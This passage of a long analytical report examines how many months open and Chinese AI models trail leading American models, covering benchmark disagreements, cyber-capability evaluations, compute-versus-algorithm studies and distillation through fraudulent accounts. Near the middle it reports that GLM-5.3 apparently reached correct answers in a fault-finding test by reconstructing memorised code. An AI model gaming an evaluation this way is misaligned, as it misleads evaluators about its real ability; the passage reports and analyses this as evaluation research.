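It then rescales the abilities so that 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

The Commerce Department also restricts China's access to chips, so CAISI has a stake in the results. But it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model performed about as well as GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

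Testers have studied cyber capability, the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, more closely than any other field. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put the lag at four to seven months. The lag had been six to ten months in the institute's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. The institute gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier on the short tasks and nearly seven on the long attack. The institute treats the long attack as weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests.

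Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found that open models trailed the leading models by 5.7 months in a test of 291 cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. It also found that the length of task the best models can complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. A lag of one doubling period implies that open models could manage tasks about half as long as the leaders could, or roughly an hour and a half against three hours.

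By the autumn Z.ai had released GLM-5.3. In the 16 October entry of *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research, Epoch AI puts the model six to seven months behind in cyber capability, using a special version of the ECI that combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks. CAISI's parent agency estimated a lag of about four months for the same model, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns*.

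Outside cyber capability, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months in September on a visual reasoning test, in which models answered questions about 60 photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Both closed and open models were improving quickly, and the best score had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months.

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months, as Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported in September. The estimate uses data from METR, a research organisation that rates models by the length of task they complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Mozilla also calculated that this task length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates continued, open models would catch up within eleven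 months, so the rates look doubtful as a forecast, though the 4.4-month lag agrees with Epoch AI's. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief described its report as partly advocacy.

| Measure | Date of estimate | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, average since 2023 | October 2025 | 3 to 3.5 |
| American tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro, all fields | May 2026 | 8 |
| ECI, January to May 2026 | May 2026 | 4 (6 under the stricter rule) |
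| American tests of GLM-5.2, all fields | July 2026 | 6 |
| British cyber tests | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| Task length | September 2026 | 4.4 |
| Furniture assembly | September 2026 | 7 |
| Cyber version of the ECI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |

All these figures apply to people who can run the best open model, usually by renting it from a company with the necessary machines. Mozilla found that the best open model small enough to run on one server scored about 10 points below the leader on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

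### Why one model gets several lags

The disagreement is easiest to see when several testers examine the same model. The table shows which closed model each tester found roughly equivalent to it.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own results | 2 months or less (Opus 4.7 to 4.8) | 2 months (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4) |
| Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months (GPT-5.4) | 2.2 months (Sonnet 4.6) |
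| British short cyber tasks | 4 months (Opus 4.6) | 5 months (Opus 4.5) |
| British simulated attack | almost 7 months (Opus 4.5) | at least 7 months (below Sonnet 4.5) |
| American tests, all fields | 6 months (GPT-5.2) | 8 months (GPT-5) |

The developers' own results are the most flattering, as expected when they choose which benchmarks to report. Z.ai's claim also covered only programming. But independent testers' estimates of the lag also differ by several months, and much of the difference seems to depend on whether developers could see the test questions in advance.

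CAISI tested software skills on two benchmarks. SWE-Bench Verified is a public set of real faults from well-known programs. In PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, the model must rewrite a program in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on SWE-Bench Verified, 6 percentage points below GPT-5.5. On PortBench it scored 42%, 36 points below GPT-5.5's 78%.

One explanation is that Chinese developers tune their models to the public benchmarks, by training on similar problems or by choosing whichever version scores best. Epoch AI also suspects this and says that open models tend to do worse on private tests. But the two software tests also involve different tasks, and GLM-5.2 may be weak at rewriting whole programs. CAISI's comparison can't separate these explanations.

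Models can also reproduce answers memorized from their training data. Irregular, a security research firm, hid faults in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reported that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful attempts the firm examined. A model that has memorized the original program can find the faults by looking for what has changed. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so memorization inflates the scores of both open and closed models and doesn't necessarily make the lag look shorter.

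Easy tests hide differences between models. On three school maths competitions, GLM-5.2 scored between 96% and 99%, as did nearly every leading model. Each test has between 30 and 58 problems, so a difference of two or three percentage points may be a single problem. Including many such tests in an average brings the follower's score closer to the leader's.

The lag also varies by field. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, CAISI found that it beat GPT-5, then three months old, on one of these mathematics tests. On SWE-Bench Verified it scored 56%, while Claude Opus 4, then more than five months old, scored 67%. The contrast was sharper for Kimi K3 in July 2026. Human judges ranked it first for designing web pages, ahead of every American model, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. On the hardest tier of the mathematics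 benchmark FrontierMath, it solved about 39% of the problems, while some American models solved close to 90%.

Testing conditions can affect results as much as the questions do. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10% without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. The UK institute made no special effort to get the best out of open models and says it probably underestimated them slightly. When Lyptus Research raised GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million tokens per task to ten million, the length of task that the model could complete half the time rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. An evaluator who gives both models a small budget may therefore miss an advantage that appears only when they work for a long time.

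The measured lag also depends on which release date is used. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that Moonshot put the model online on 23 October but would not release the weights until 4 November. The lag is twelve days longer if it is measured to the release of the weights.

Indexes also change their tests. On 17 July, Kimi K3 scored 57 on Artificial Analysis's index and Claude Fable 5 scored 60. By mid-September the company had switched to a harder set of tests, on which Kimi K3 scored 44 and the newer Fable 5.1 scored 53. The gap grew from three points to nine, but the tests and the leader had both changed, so we can't tell from these scores how much ground Moonshot had lost. A fair comparison over time has to rescore the old models on the new tests, as yaroslavvb did. But that analysis can't reliably rank the models of 2023, because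 nearly all of them fail tests hard enough for the models of 2026.

### Levels that followers have not reached

A lag can be measured only once a follower has caught up, so the average excludes advances that no follower has matched. If followers close the easy gaps quickly and leave the hard ones open, the average lag understates how long a typical advantage lasts.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, and the company restricted it because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI estimated that it was about seven months ahead of the existing trend in cyber capability. A follower that continued to trail the trend by six or seven months would therefore match Mythos Preview only after 13 or 14 months.

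Early evidence on whether followers can do better is mixed. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared models on 41 weaknesses in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. The most capable American models achieved the most serious result, running code of their own choosing, in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. On a simulated company network, however, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best American models. According to Reuters, Anthropic reported in September that GLM-5.3 had developed working attacks in 12% of its attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. Z.ai had launched GLM-5.3 in August, so on that one test a follower had nearly caught up within a few months.

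The UK institute's estimate of four to seven months describes how quickly open models reached the level of closed models released up to February. The institute likewise does not treat it as a prediction of when open models will match the jump in April.

Published scores also exclude models that the leaders have built but not released. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and uses it privately until April, and a follower releases an equally good one in August. The public lag is four months, but the follower reached that level seven months after the leader. The follower may have kept its model back for a while as well, so the full calculation is:

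lag in development = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

Reuters reported that Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for extra safety tests. If the follower in the example had done the same, the lag in development would be six and a half months. Leaders' delays can be much longer: OpenAI probably kept GPT-3 to itself for seven months. Nobody outside the companies knows the current delays, and Epoch AI lists unreleased models as one of two reasons its figure may be too low.

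Access restrictions create a similar problem for measures of distance. On the browser test, GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points, GPT-5.5 about 41% and Mythos Preview 57%. GLM-5.2 was therefore either 19 or 36 points behind the best model, depending on whether the frontier includes Mythos Preview, which few people may use.

### A gap that closes and widens at once

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that a gap can close on one measure while it widens on a closely related one. The paper compares two hypothetical developers, one that raises its spending on compute exponentially and a poorer one with a fixed budget. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. If the measure has a maximum, such as 100% of answers correct, the poorer developer eventually catches up because both approach that maximum. If it has no maximum, the gap lasts for ever and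 may keep growing, unless the measure rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

Suppose a model has a probability ε of getting each step of a task wrong, and one mistake ruins the task. It completes a task of *n* steps with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, so it has an even chance of completing a task of about 0.69/ε steps. Halving the error rate doubles that length but barely affects the score on short tasks, which the model already completes nearly every time.

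In the following illustration, the leader cuts its error rate tenfold in a year and the follower cuts its own fivefold.

| | Leader at start | Follower at start | Leader a year later | Follower a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per step | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| Success on a ten-step task | 99.0% | 98.0% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Longest task at even odds | 693 steps | 346 steps | 6,931 steps | 1,733 steps |

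For the same two models, the gap on the ten-step task shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.3, while the leader's advantage in task length grows from twofold to fourfold. An analyst could therefore truthfully report either a narrowing or a widening gap.

Whether a user chooses the leader's model or the follower's depends on what they need. Fogelson and colleagues describe a software engineer who checks the model's work every few hours and wants each piece to be right. For that engineer, the follower's model soon becomes almost as good as the leader's. Another engineer, who wants to hand over the longest possible job, will keep paying for the better model.

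Measuring in months avoids part of this problem. Assuming the leader had been improving at the same rate beforehand, the follower starts the year with an error rate the leader reached 3.6 months earlier and ends it with one the leader reached 7.2 months earlier. These lags are the same for short and long tasks, because scores on both depend only on the error rate. So the follower's lag doubles during a year in which its score on short tasks converges with the leader's. But in practice, a benchmark with a few hundred questions cannot distinguish 99.6% from 99.9%, so the follower will appear to have caught up.

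Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that secret algorithms could slow the poorer developer considerably. It would still catch up eventually on measures with a maximum, as long as some progress continued to reach everyone.

### The reports of a nine-month lag

In November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that Chinese models, then three to six months behind, could soon trail by as much as nine. The article cites reports that the United States had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries, and that Z.ai had postponed releases as a result. It adds that American companies were making their models harder to distil. The nine-month estimate assumes that this would slow Chinese developers further.

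The article gives no calculation for the nine-month figure, so it is better read as a conditional forecast than a measurement. Epoch AI measured a gap of six to seven months in cyber capability alone, but the article describes it as a general gap in intelligence.

It also cites the gap in scores on Artificial Analysis's index, where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47. That 18-point gap is larger than the 11 or 12 points that EconoTimes reported in December, and neither article explains how it chose its figures. A few weeks earlier, when Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, Franzen had placed it above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same company's index. Tom's Hardware notes that Artificial Analysis had since added tests on which Chinese models did worse, including one that measures how often a model makes things up.

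The leaders clearly improved that autumn, but nobody will know how many months the Chinese laboratories trail Fable 5.2 until one of them matches it. If that happens in March 2027, the lag will have been about four months, however large the gap looked in November.

The earlier figures don't show a clear trend either. Epoch AI's general estimate rose slightly between October 2025 and May 2026, while the estimate for cyber capability from the UK institute AISI fell. In yaroslavvb's analysis, the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and had dropped to 2 to 3.5 months by mid-2026. AISI had also concluded from other organisations' data that the general gap had narrowed over two years, to between 4 and 8 months.

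### What a lag can show about publication

A lag measures how long the leader was alone at a given level of capability, at least among publicly available models. Based on the estimates for 2026, an American company that releases a better model can expect an open model to match it within about half a year on most tests, and perhaps later on long or unfamiliar tasks. A lab can use this to judge how long an advance is likely to protect its lead.

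When the leader has kept its methods secret, as with o1, the lag is also the most time that publishing them could have saved followers. The lag doesn't set this limit when the leader has published, because the papers have already shortened it by an unknown amount, and the same lag could result from many mixtures of borrowing and independent research.

A whole model's lag is also a poor guide to how fast a single technique spreads. Moonshot can adopt an attention method from DeepSeek and still be months behind OpenAI because it has fewer chips, less data or weaker methods elsewhere. Followers seem to do worse on private tests and long tasks, but any of these disadvantages could be the reason.

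Followers may also reach the leader's level by a different route. In the UK institute's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5 on short cyber tasks five months after Opus 4.5 was released. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. Prices include profit margins and can be set below cost, but a 45-fold difference suggests that DeepSeek had not simply rebuilt Anthropic's model. DeepSeek's five-month lag could reflect what it learned from others, the efficiency of its own designs, or a shortage of compute. Separating these explanations requires data on what each developer spent as well as how its models scored.

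## Compute or secret methods: what statistical studies find

OpenAI could give away most of its advantage by describing its methods if it leads because nobody else has them, but it gives away little if it leads because it has more chips. Researchers have tried to tell these cases apart by comparing the compute used to train many models with the models' test scores.

### A regression on 809 models

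Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most were open models from a public leaderboard, and the rest included closed ones such as GPT-4.5. They calculated training compute with the rule of six operations per weight per token. For performance they used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and adjusted the scores so that pure guessing earned zero. They then fitted this equation:

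ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + residual

The left-hand side is the score in log-odds. Going from 50% to 73% adds one unit, and so does going from 73% to 88%, because extra points are harder to gain near the top.

| Term | What it stands for | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Larger models trained on more text | Ten times the compute adds 0.79 |
| Period | Progress that reached developers in general | Worth 7.5 times the compute between the first period and the last |
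| Developer | One company's lasting advantages, or "secret sauce" | Up to 61 times the compute |
| Residual | Everything else about a particular model | A 41-fold range within the major developers |

Any advantage in the equation can be converted into compute. With compute and the kind of developer held equal, models from the last period scored 0.69 higher in log-odds than models from the first. Ten times the compute adds 0.79, so the later models' advantage is equivalent to having 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5, times the compute. The 61-fold figure compares Microsoft and Nvidia with small developers. DeepSeek's advantage over small developers was only 2.3-fold.

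It is hard to divide the variation in scores among these terms because they overlap. Companies with good methods often have a lot of compute too. Suppose compute alone explained 40% of the variation, the developer alone 25%, and the two together 50%. If compute comes first in the calculation, it gets 40% and the developer gets the remaining 10%. If the developer comes first, each gets 25%. A Shapley decomposition, a technique from game theory, averages over the possible orders, which gives compute 32.5% and the developer 17.5%.

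In the real data, compute explained 32% of the variation among all 809 models and 45% among models from ten major developers. The developer's share was 14% to 34%, depending on which models the sample included, and shared progress explained 3% to 10%. In the full sample, 47% of the variation remained unexplained.

Shared progress matters more than its small share suggests, because an improvement that every developer receives can't explain why one model beats another released in the same month. A developer that missed out on all the shared progress would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to keep up. Publication accounts for only part of this progress, because the period term also includes methods that spread through staff moves or that several companies found independently.

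Nearly all of the shared progress had occurred by the middle period, from October 2023 to June 2024, and the estimate for the last period is no higher. This is consistent with the field's leaders having stopped publishing, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that they did.

### The best models and the small ones

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. The figure comes from breaking down the scores of two models, Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best of the first period, and GPT-4.5, the best of the last. Compute accounted for 77% of the first model's performance and 88% of the second's. Such percentages depend partly on the choice of small developers as the zero point for the developer term. The changes between models are easier to interpret:

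| Source of change, in log-odds | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model scoring at least 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Particular model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total, allowing for rounding | +2.5 | +0.1 |

GPT-4.5 used an estimated 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, a much larger difference than the 7.5-fold gain from shared methods.

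The right-hand column tracks the least compute a major developer needed to reach a low score of 15%. Nvidia's Minitron 4B needed about a fiftieth of the compute of Google's earlier Flan-UL2. Shared progress and the developer's own advantages contributed about equally to the reduction. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 8,000.

Methods matter less for the best models because their developers also increased compute enormously. A company that can't buy more chips must get nearly all its progress from methods and data. The finding that compute drives the frontier may reassure OpenAI that publishing a paper won't let a start-up overtake it, but it also implies that the start-up could gain a great deal from the paper.

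### How firm the frontier result is

OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's compute, so Mertens and colleagues used an estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai. They acknowledge that such figures are very uncertain. By their equation, GPT-4.5 should have scored about 0.5 higher than it did, a shortfall equivalent to losing three-quarters of its compute. The rest of the −1.3 in the table is because Llama 2 70B did better than predicted. The shortfall could mean that GPT-4.5 was an inefficient model, or that the compute estimate is too high. If the true compute were a tenth of the estimate, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to 2.1.

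Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai estimates and again found that compute mattered most. The best model in that version is DeepSeek-V3, with about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, is 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Mertens and colleagues seem to have counted all of V3's weights, although the model uses only a small share of them for each token.

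Between Llama 2 70B and DeepSeek-V3, the best score rose by about 1.8 in log-odds, and the paper attributes 1.5 of that to compute. With Epoch AI's figure, compute would contribute only about 0.6, and better methods and data would have to explain most of the rise. This correction would also make DeepSeek look much more efficient than the 2.3-fold figure suggests. It is rough, however, because changing the compute of every mixture-of-experts model would also change β.

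The value of β also depends on which models the sample includes. Among major developers' larger models, ten times the compute added only 0.47, compared with 0.79 in the full sample. At that rate, compute would account for about two-thirds of the gain between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5 (about 1.7 of 2.5).

The study provides little evidence about the companies whose secrets matter most. The estimated advantages of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI are not statistically significant, because the sample contains few of their models. The central estimate for OpenAI is about ten times the efficiency of a small developer, but the 95% range runs from a fifth of that developer's efficiency to over 500 times it. These results are consistent with OpenAI having enormously valuable secrets or none.

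People inside the companies describe many separate advances. Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that every frontier company regularly finds improvements. He said most have the same effect as using around 1.2 times the compute, some about twice, and a few about ten times. He guessed that together they were equivalent to about four times the compute each year. Byrnes, who has no experience of training language models, suspects that this estimate counts some hardware improvements twice.

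A fixed developer effect also misses temporary secrets. If OpenAI has a technique six months before anyone else, the developer term averages the benefit over all of OpenAI's models, and some of the benefit ends up in the residual. After rivals adopt the technique, its benefit counts as shared progress. Open models now reach the leaders' level in about half a year on most tests, so temporary secrets may be the main kind that publication gives away.

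Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because they couldn't measure the compute such models use while answering. When they added ten, progress at the frontier depended less on training compute, though it remained the largest factor. The data end in March 2025, before most reasoning models appeared, so the 80 to 90% figure is probably a poor guide to the period since then.

Finally, the developer term includes much more than methods. A company with better training text or a stronger teacher model will look more efficient even if it uses the same algorithms as everyone else. Idahl's *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training* cites reported gains of six to nine times from selecting, filtering and generating data. Microsoft's large advantage may owe a lot to its small Phi models, which it trained heavily on text written by other models. A company with this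 kind of advantage could publish its training method and keep most of its lead, as long as it kept its data private.

### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

In April 2026 Epoch AI considered whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute, such as many Chinese laboratories, could make up for the shortage. These companies could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the leaders' outputs. Each approach would narrow the gap only if it helped them more than it helped the leaders.

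A shortage of chips can encourage invention, because a company has to look for savings and loses less money when a risky idea fails in a small training run. DeepSeek's MLA and GRPO are examples. But AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, so the leaders, which have more compute, can test many more ideas. They can also pay more. Epoch AI puts the pay of junior researchers at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, and Epoch AI doubts that smaller companies will out-invent them.

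Copying saves a follower the cost of research, but the leaders can also copy smaller companies and hire their researchers. Epoch AI also cites an economic study in which a firm's market value rose by 2 to 3% when other firms working on similar technology raised their research spending by 10%. Epoch AI acknowledges that market value doesn't measure AI capability, but an effect this small gives little reason to expect copying to offset a tenfold disadvantage.

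Epoch AI concludes that rivals probably can't close the gap with the leaders by inventing and copying methods, but might narrow it several-fold by training on the leaders' outputs. It allows for exceptions such as reasoning models.

Copying helps both sides in the field as a whole, but this doesn't apply to a leader's decision to publish its own secret. OpenAI learns nothing from its own paper, though it may eventually benefit if followers improve the technique and publish the result.

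Epoch AI was also asking whether followers can draw level with the leaders, not how much sooner publication lets them reach a given capability.

### Could rivals have found the techniques alone?

If a technique took huge experiments to develop, a company short of compute would be unlikely to discover it independently. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 techniques that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. For each technique, he added up the compute used in all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it.

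| Technique | Purpose | Compute in the original paper (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | Basic design of the model | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| FlashAttention (2022) | The same attention calculation, done faster | 6 × 10²⁰ |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Balance between model size and amount of text | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| Multi-head latent attention (2024) | Less memory for long texts | 1.6 × 10²³ |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Predicting several tokens at once | 3.9 × 10²³ |

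Google's experiments for the transformer paper ran on a single machine with eight chips and used less than a seven-thousandth of the compute that later trained GPT-3. Nine of the 36 techniques needed negligible calculation because they do mathematically identical work faster, though testing several of them required many chips. A developer limited to GPT-2's training compute, or to eight Nvidia H100 chips, could still have run the published experiments for about half the techniques.

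Barnett concludes that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow the discovery of new algorithms in rival countries. This supports the view that rivals would find the techniques themselves, although it covers only whether limited access to chips would hold them back.

But his catalogue also shows that DeepSeek took most of its techniques from others. Of the 17 he counts in DeepSeek-V3, he credits 12 to outsiders and five to DeepSeek, and he thinks even five is too high because developers tend to cite their own work. By his figures, the published experiments behind the 12 outside techniques used about 5.7 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a seventh of Epoch AI's estimate for training R1. DeepSeek had enough compute to repeat them, so the papers mostly saved it the work of coming up with the ideas and finding out which ones worked.

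Barnett also counts only the runs described in each final paper, which leaves out most of the search for a method, including failed attempts, earlier research and later tests on larger models. If a laboratory tries ten ideas for every one that works, and each idea takes the same amount of compute, each success takes ten times the compute reported in its paper. His list excludes closed models and everything done after pretraining, such as the reinforcement learning behind o1.

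The compute used to develop a new technique also rose about 2.5-fold a year, excluding techniques that needed almost no calculation. If that trend continued to 2028, developing a typical technique would take 10²⁴ FLOP and the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s. Large Chinese companies could manage that, but few universities could, so publication may become more valuable to the smallest groups.

### Other accounts of where progress comes from

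Other estimates give methods a larger role than Mertens and colleagues do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a finding by Whitfill and colleagues that algorithms account for 46% of the growth in the length of tasks AI models can complete, and compute for the rest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, and algorithmic efficiency two- to sixfold. Measured in orders of magnitude, algorithms would then account for 30% to 53% of the combined growth.

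None of these figures is precise. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) reports estimates that better software reduces the compute needed by a factor of anywhere from 1.1 to 300 a year. Epoch AI's own best guess is a factor of 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. It notes that one of its earlier estimates relied on the clearly false assumption that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time.

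In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues doubt that compute and methods can be separated at all. They trained small models with and without various improvements and measured how much compute each one saved. Most saved little, except the transformer, which they compared with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a low level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Extrapolated to the scale of notable models in 2023, the saving would be 352-fold. The Chinchilla correction, which also matters more in larger models, saved another 3.7-fold. Together, these two changes made up 88% of the progress the researchers could account for, counted in orders of magnitude.

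Google published the transformer in 2017, and DeepMind published Chinchilla in 2022. Nearly every language model that Mertens and colleagues studied was a transformer, so part of the improvement they attribute to compute depends on a published design that uses compute well. If Google had kept the transformer secret, rivals would have got much less from the same number of chips.

These results also complicate Barnett's conclusion. Testing the transformer took little compute in 2017, but a small test shows only a small part of its eventual benefit. Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers may overlook such a technique until someone commits a lot of compute to it. Conversely, Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, on the many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." So when a leader reports that a method works in a very large model, a rival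 with less compute learns something it could not have tested itself.

The 352-fold figure is extrapolated from models with at most 29 million weights, which used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of the models it describes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up. Companies that can't scale up might look for different methods and find some that the leaders have missed.

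Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers have gained most from better algorithms, but Mertens and colleagues find that methods matter most for small models. The results may differ because of training data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test. Mertens and colleagues' regression counts good data as part of a developer's efficiency advantage.

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argued that much of the progress usually credited to algorithms came from data. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested this for *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) by training small models with combinations of public recipes and public collections of text from 2019 to 2025. The newer text made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Patel and Han caution that careful selection of text may matter less for large models,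 which can absorb poor text more easily, and that newer recipes may help mainly by making very large training runs possible.

Changing the text and the recipe together produced a gain of about 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over the six years. Because everything used was public, this is a fairly direct measure of how much published work helps a small developer that does no research of its own.

Byrnes describes an even larger saving. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on computing to train GPT-2 in 2019. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has since released nanochat, a program that trains a model of similar ability in three hours for $73. As a rough guess, Byrnes attributes a factor of 6 in this 600-fold fall to cheaper hardware and the remaining factor of 100 to better algorithms, more efficient code and better data, all of which anyone can download.

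## Learning without publication: distillation, staff moves and theft

Anyone can download the text and recipes in those experiments. Followers also learn from work that leaders try to keep private, by training on the answers of a leader's models, hiring its staff or stealing its files. Sernau and Zuckerberg both treated such leaks as a reason not to bother with secrecy. That reasoning holds only if leaks reach about as many rivals as publication would, about as soon, and give them much the same knowledge.

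### What a model's answers give away

To distil a rival's model, a developer sends it many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own "student" model to predict them one token at a time. This makes the student more likely to produce similar answers. If the questions were about fixing faulty programs, the student gets better at fixing programs, including ones that were never given to the rival's model.

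A teacher model's answers don't reveal how the rival built it. A student model can learn to check its work from a reasoning model's text, but the student's developer still won't know what reinforcement learning produced that behavior, what data it needed, or which attempts failed. When the rival releases a better model, the developer has to collect new answers. Epoch AI likewise regards distillation mainly as a way to catch up with the leaders, not to overtake them.

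How much ability distillation transfers depends on the subject and on the size of the student model. Epoch AI uses MATH (competition math problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) to compare the Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers.

| Model | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion weights | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 93.9% | 59.1% |
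| Qwen, 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Each GPQA question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The smallest student reached 86% of R1's score in mathematics, but only about a fifth of R1's margin over guessing in science. Science questions probably depend more on memorized facts, and a small model has little room to store them. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's small "mini" models also tend to do badly on tasks that require recalling a lot of knowledge.

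Epoch AI's estimate of a several-fold saving across many subjects relies on looser comparisons. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so distillation alone saved at most sixfold. OpenAI's mini models may have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet people preferred GPT-5's answers to GPT-5-mini's only about 56% of the time. However, OpenAI has complete access to its own models, while a rival has only the text it can get.

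A leader can also limit distillation by keeping its strongest model from most customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Epoch AI cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's view that, to reason well in many different settings, a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning on its own attempts. A follower would therefore still have to build the systems for that training and pay to run them.

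### Anthropic's accusations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says the laboratories reached Claude through resellers, since Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China.

Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way, or about 7,700 per exchange. The table applies the same rate to the other two companies, but this is a guess because their exchanges may have been longer or shorter.

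| Laboratory | Exchanges alleged | Tokens at that rate | Main abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 100 billion | Programming and using software tools |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 26 billion | The same, plus data analysis, vision and operating a computer |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.2 billion | Reasoning, grading answers, politically safe replies |

DeepSeek, the most famous of the three, accounts for about 1% of the exchanges. At this rate it would have collected less than a third of the 4 billion tokens that are enough to distil R1. MiniMax would have collected 25 times those 4 billion tokens, which Lambert thinks is enough to noticeably improve a model's later training.

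Token counts may understate what DeepSeek gained, though. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. Such grades are only a few tokens each but can steer a whole training run. Anthropic says distillers also collect tasks for their own models to practise on. A model's outputs can therefore help a follower with the reinforcement learning that Lambert says distillation can't replace, although the follower still has to run it.

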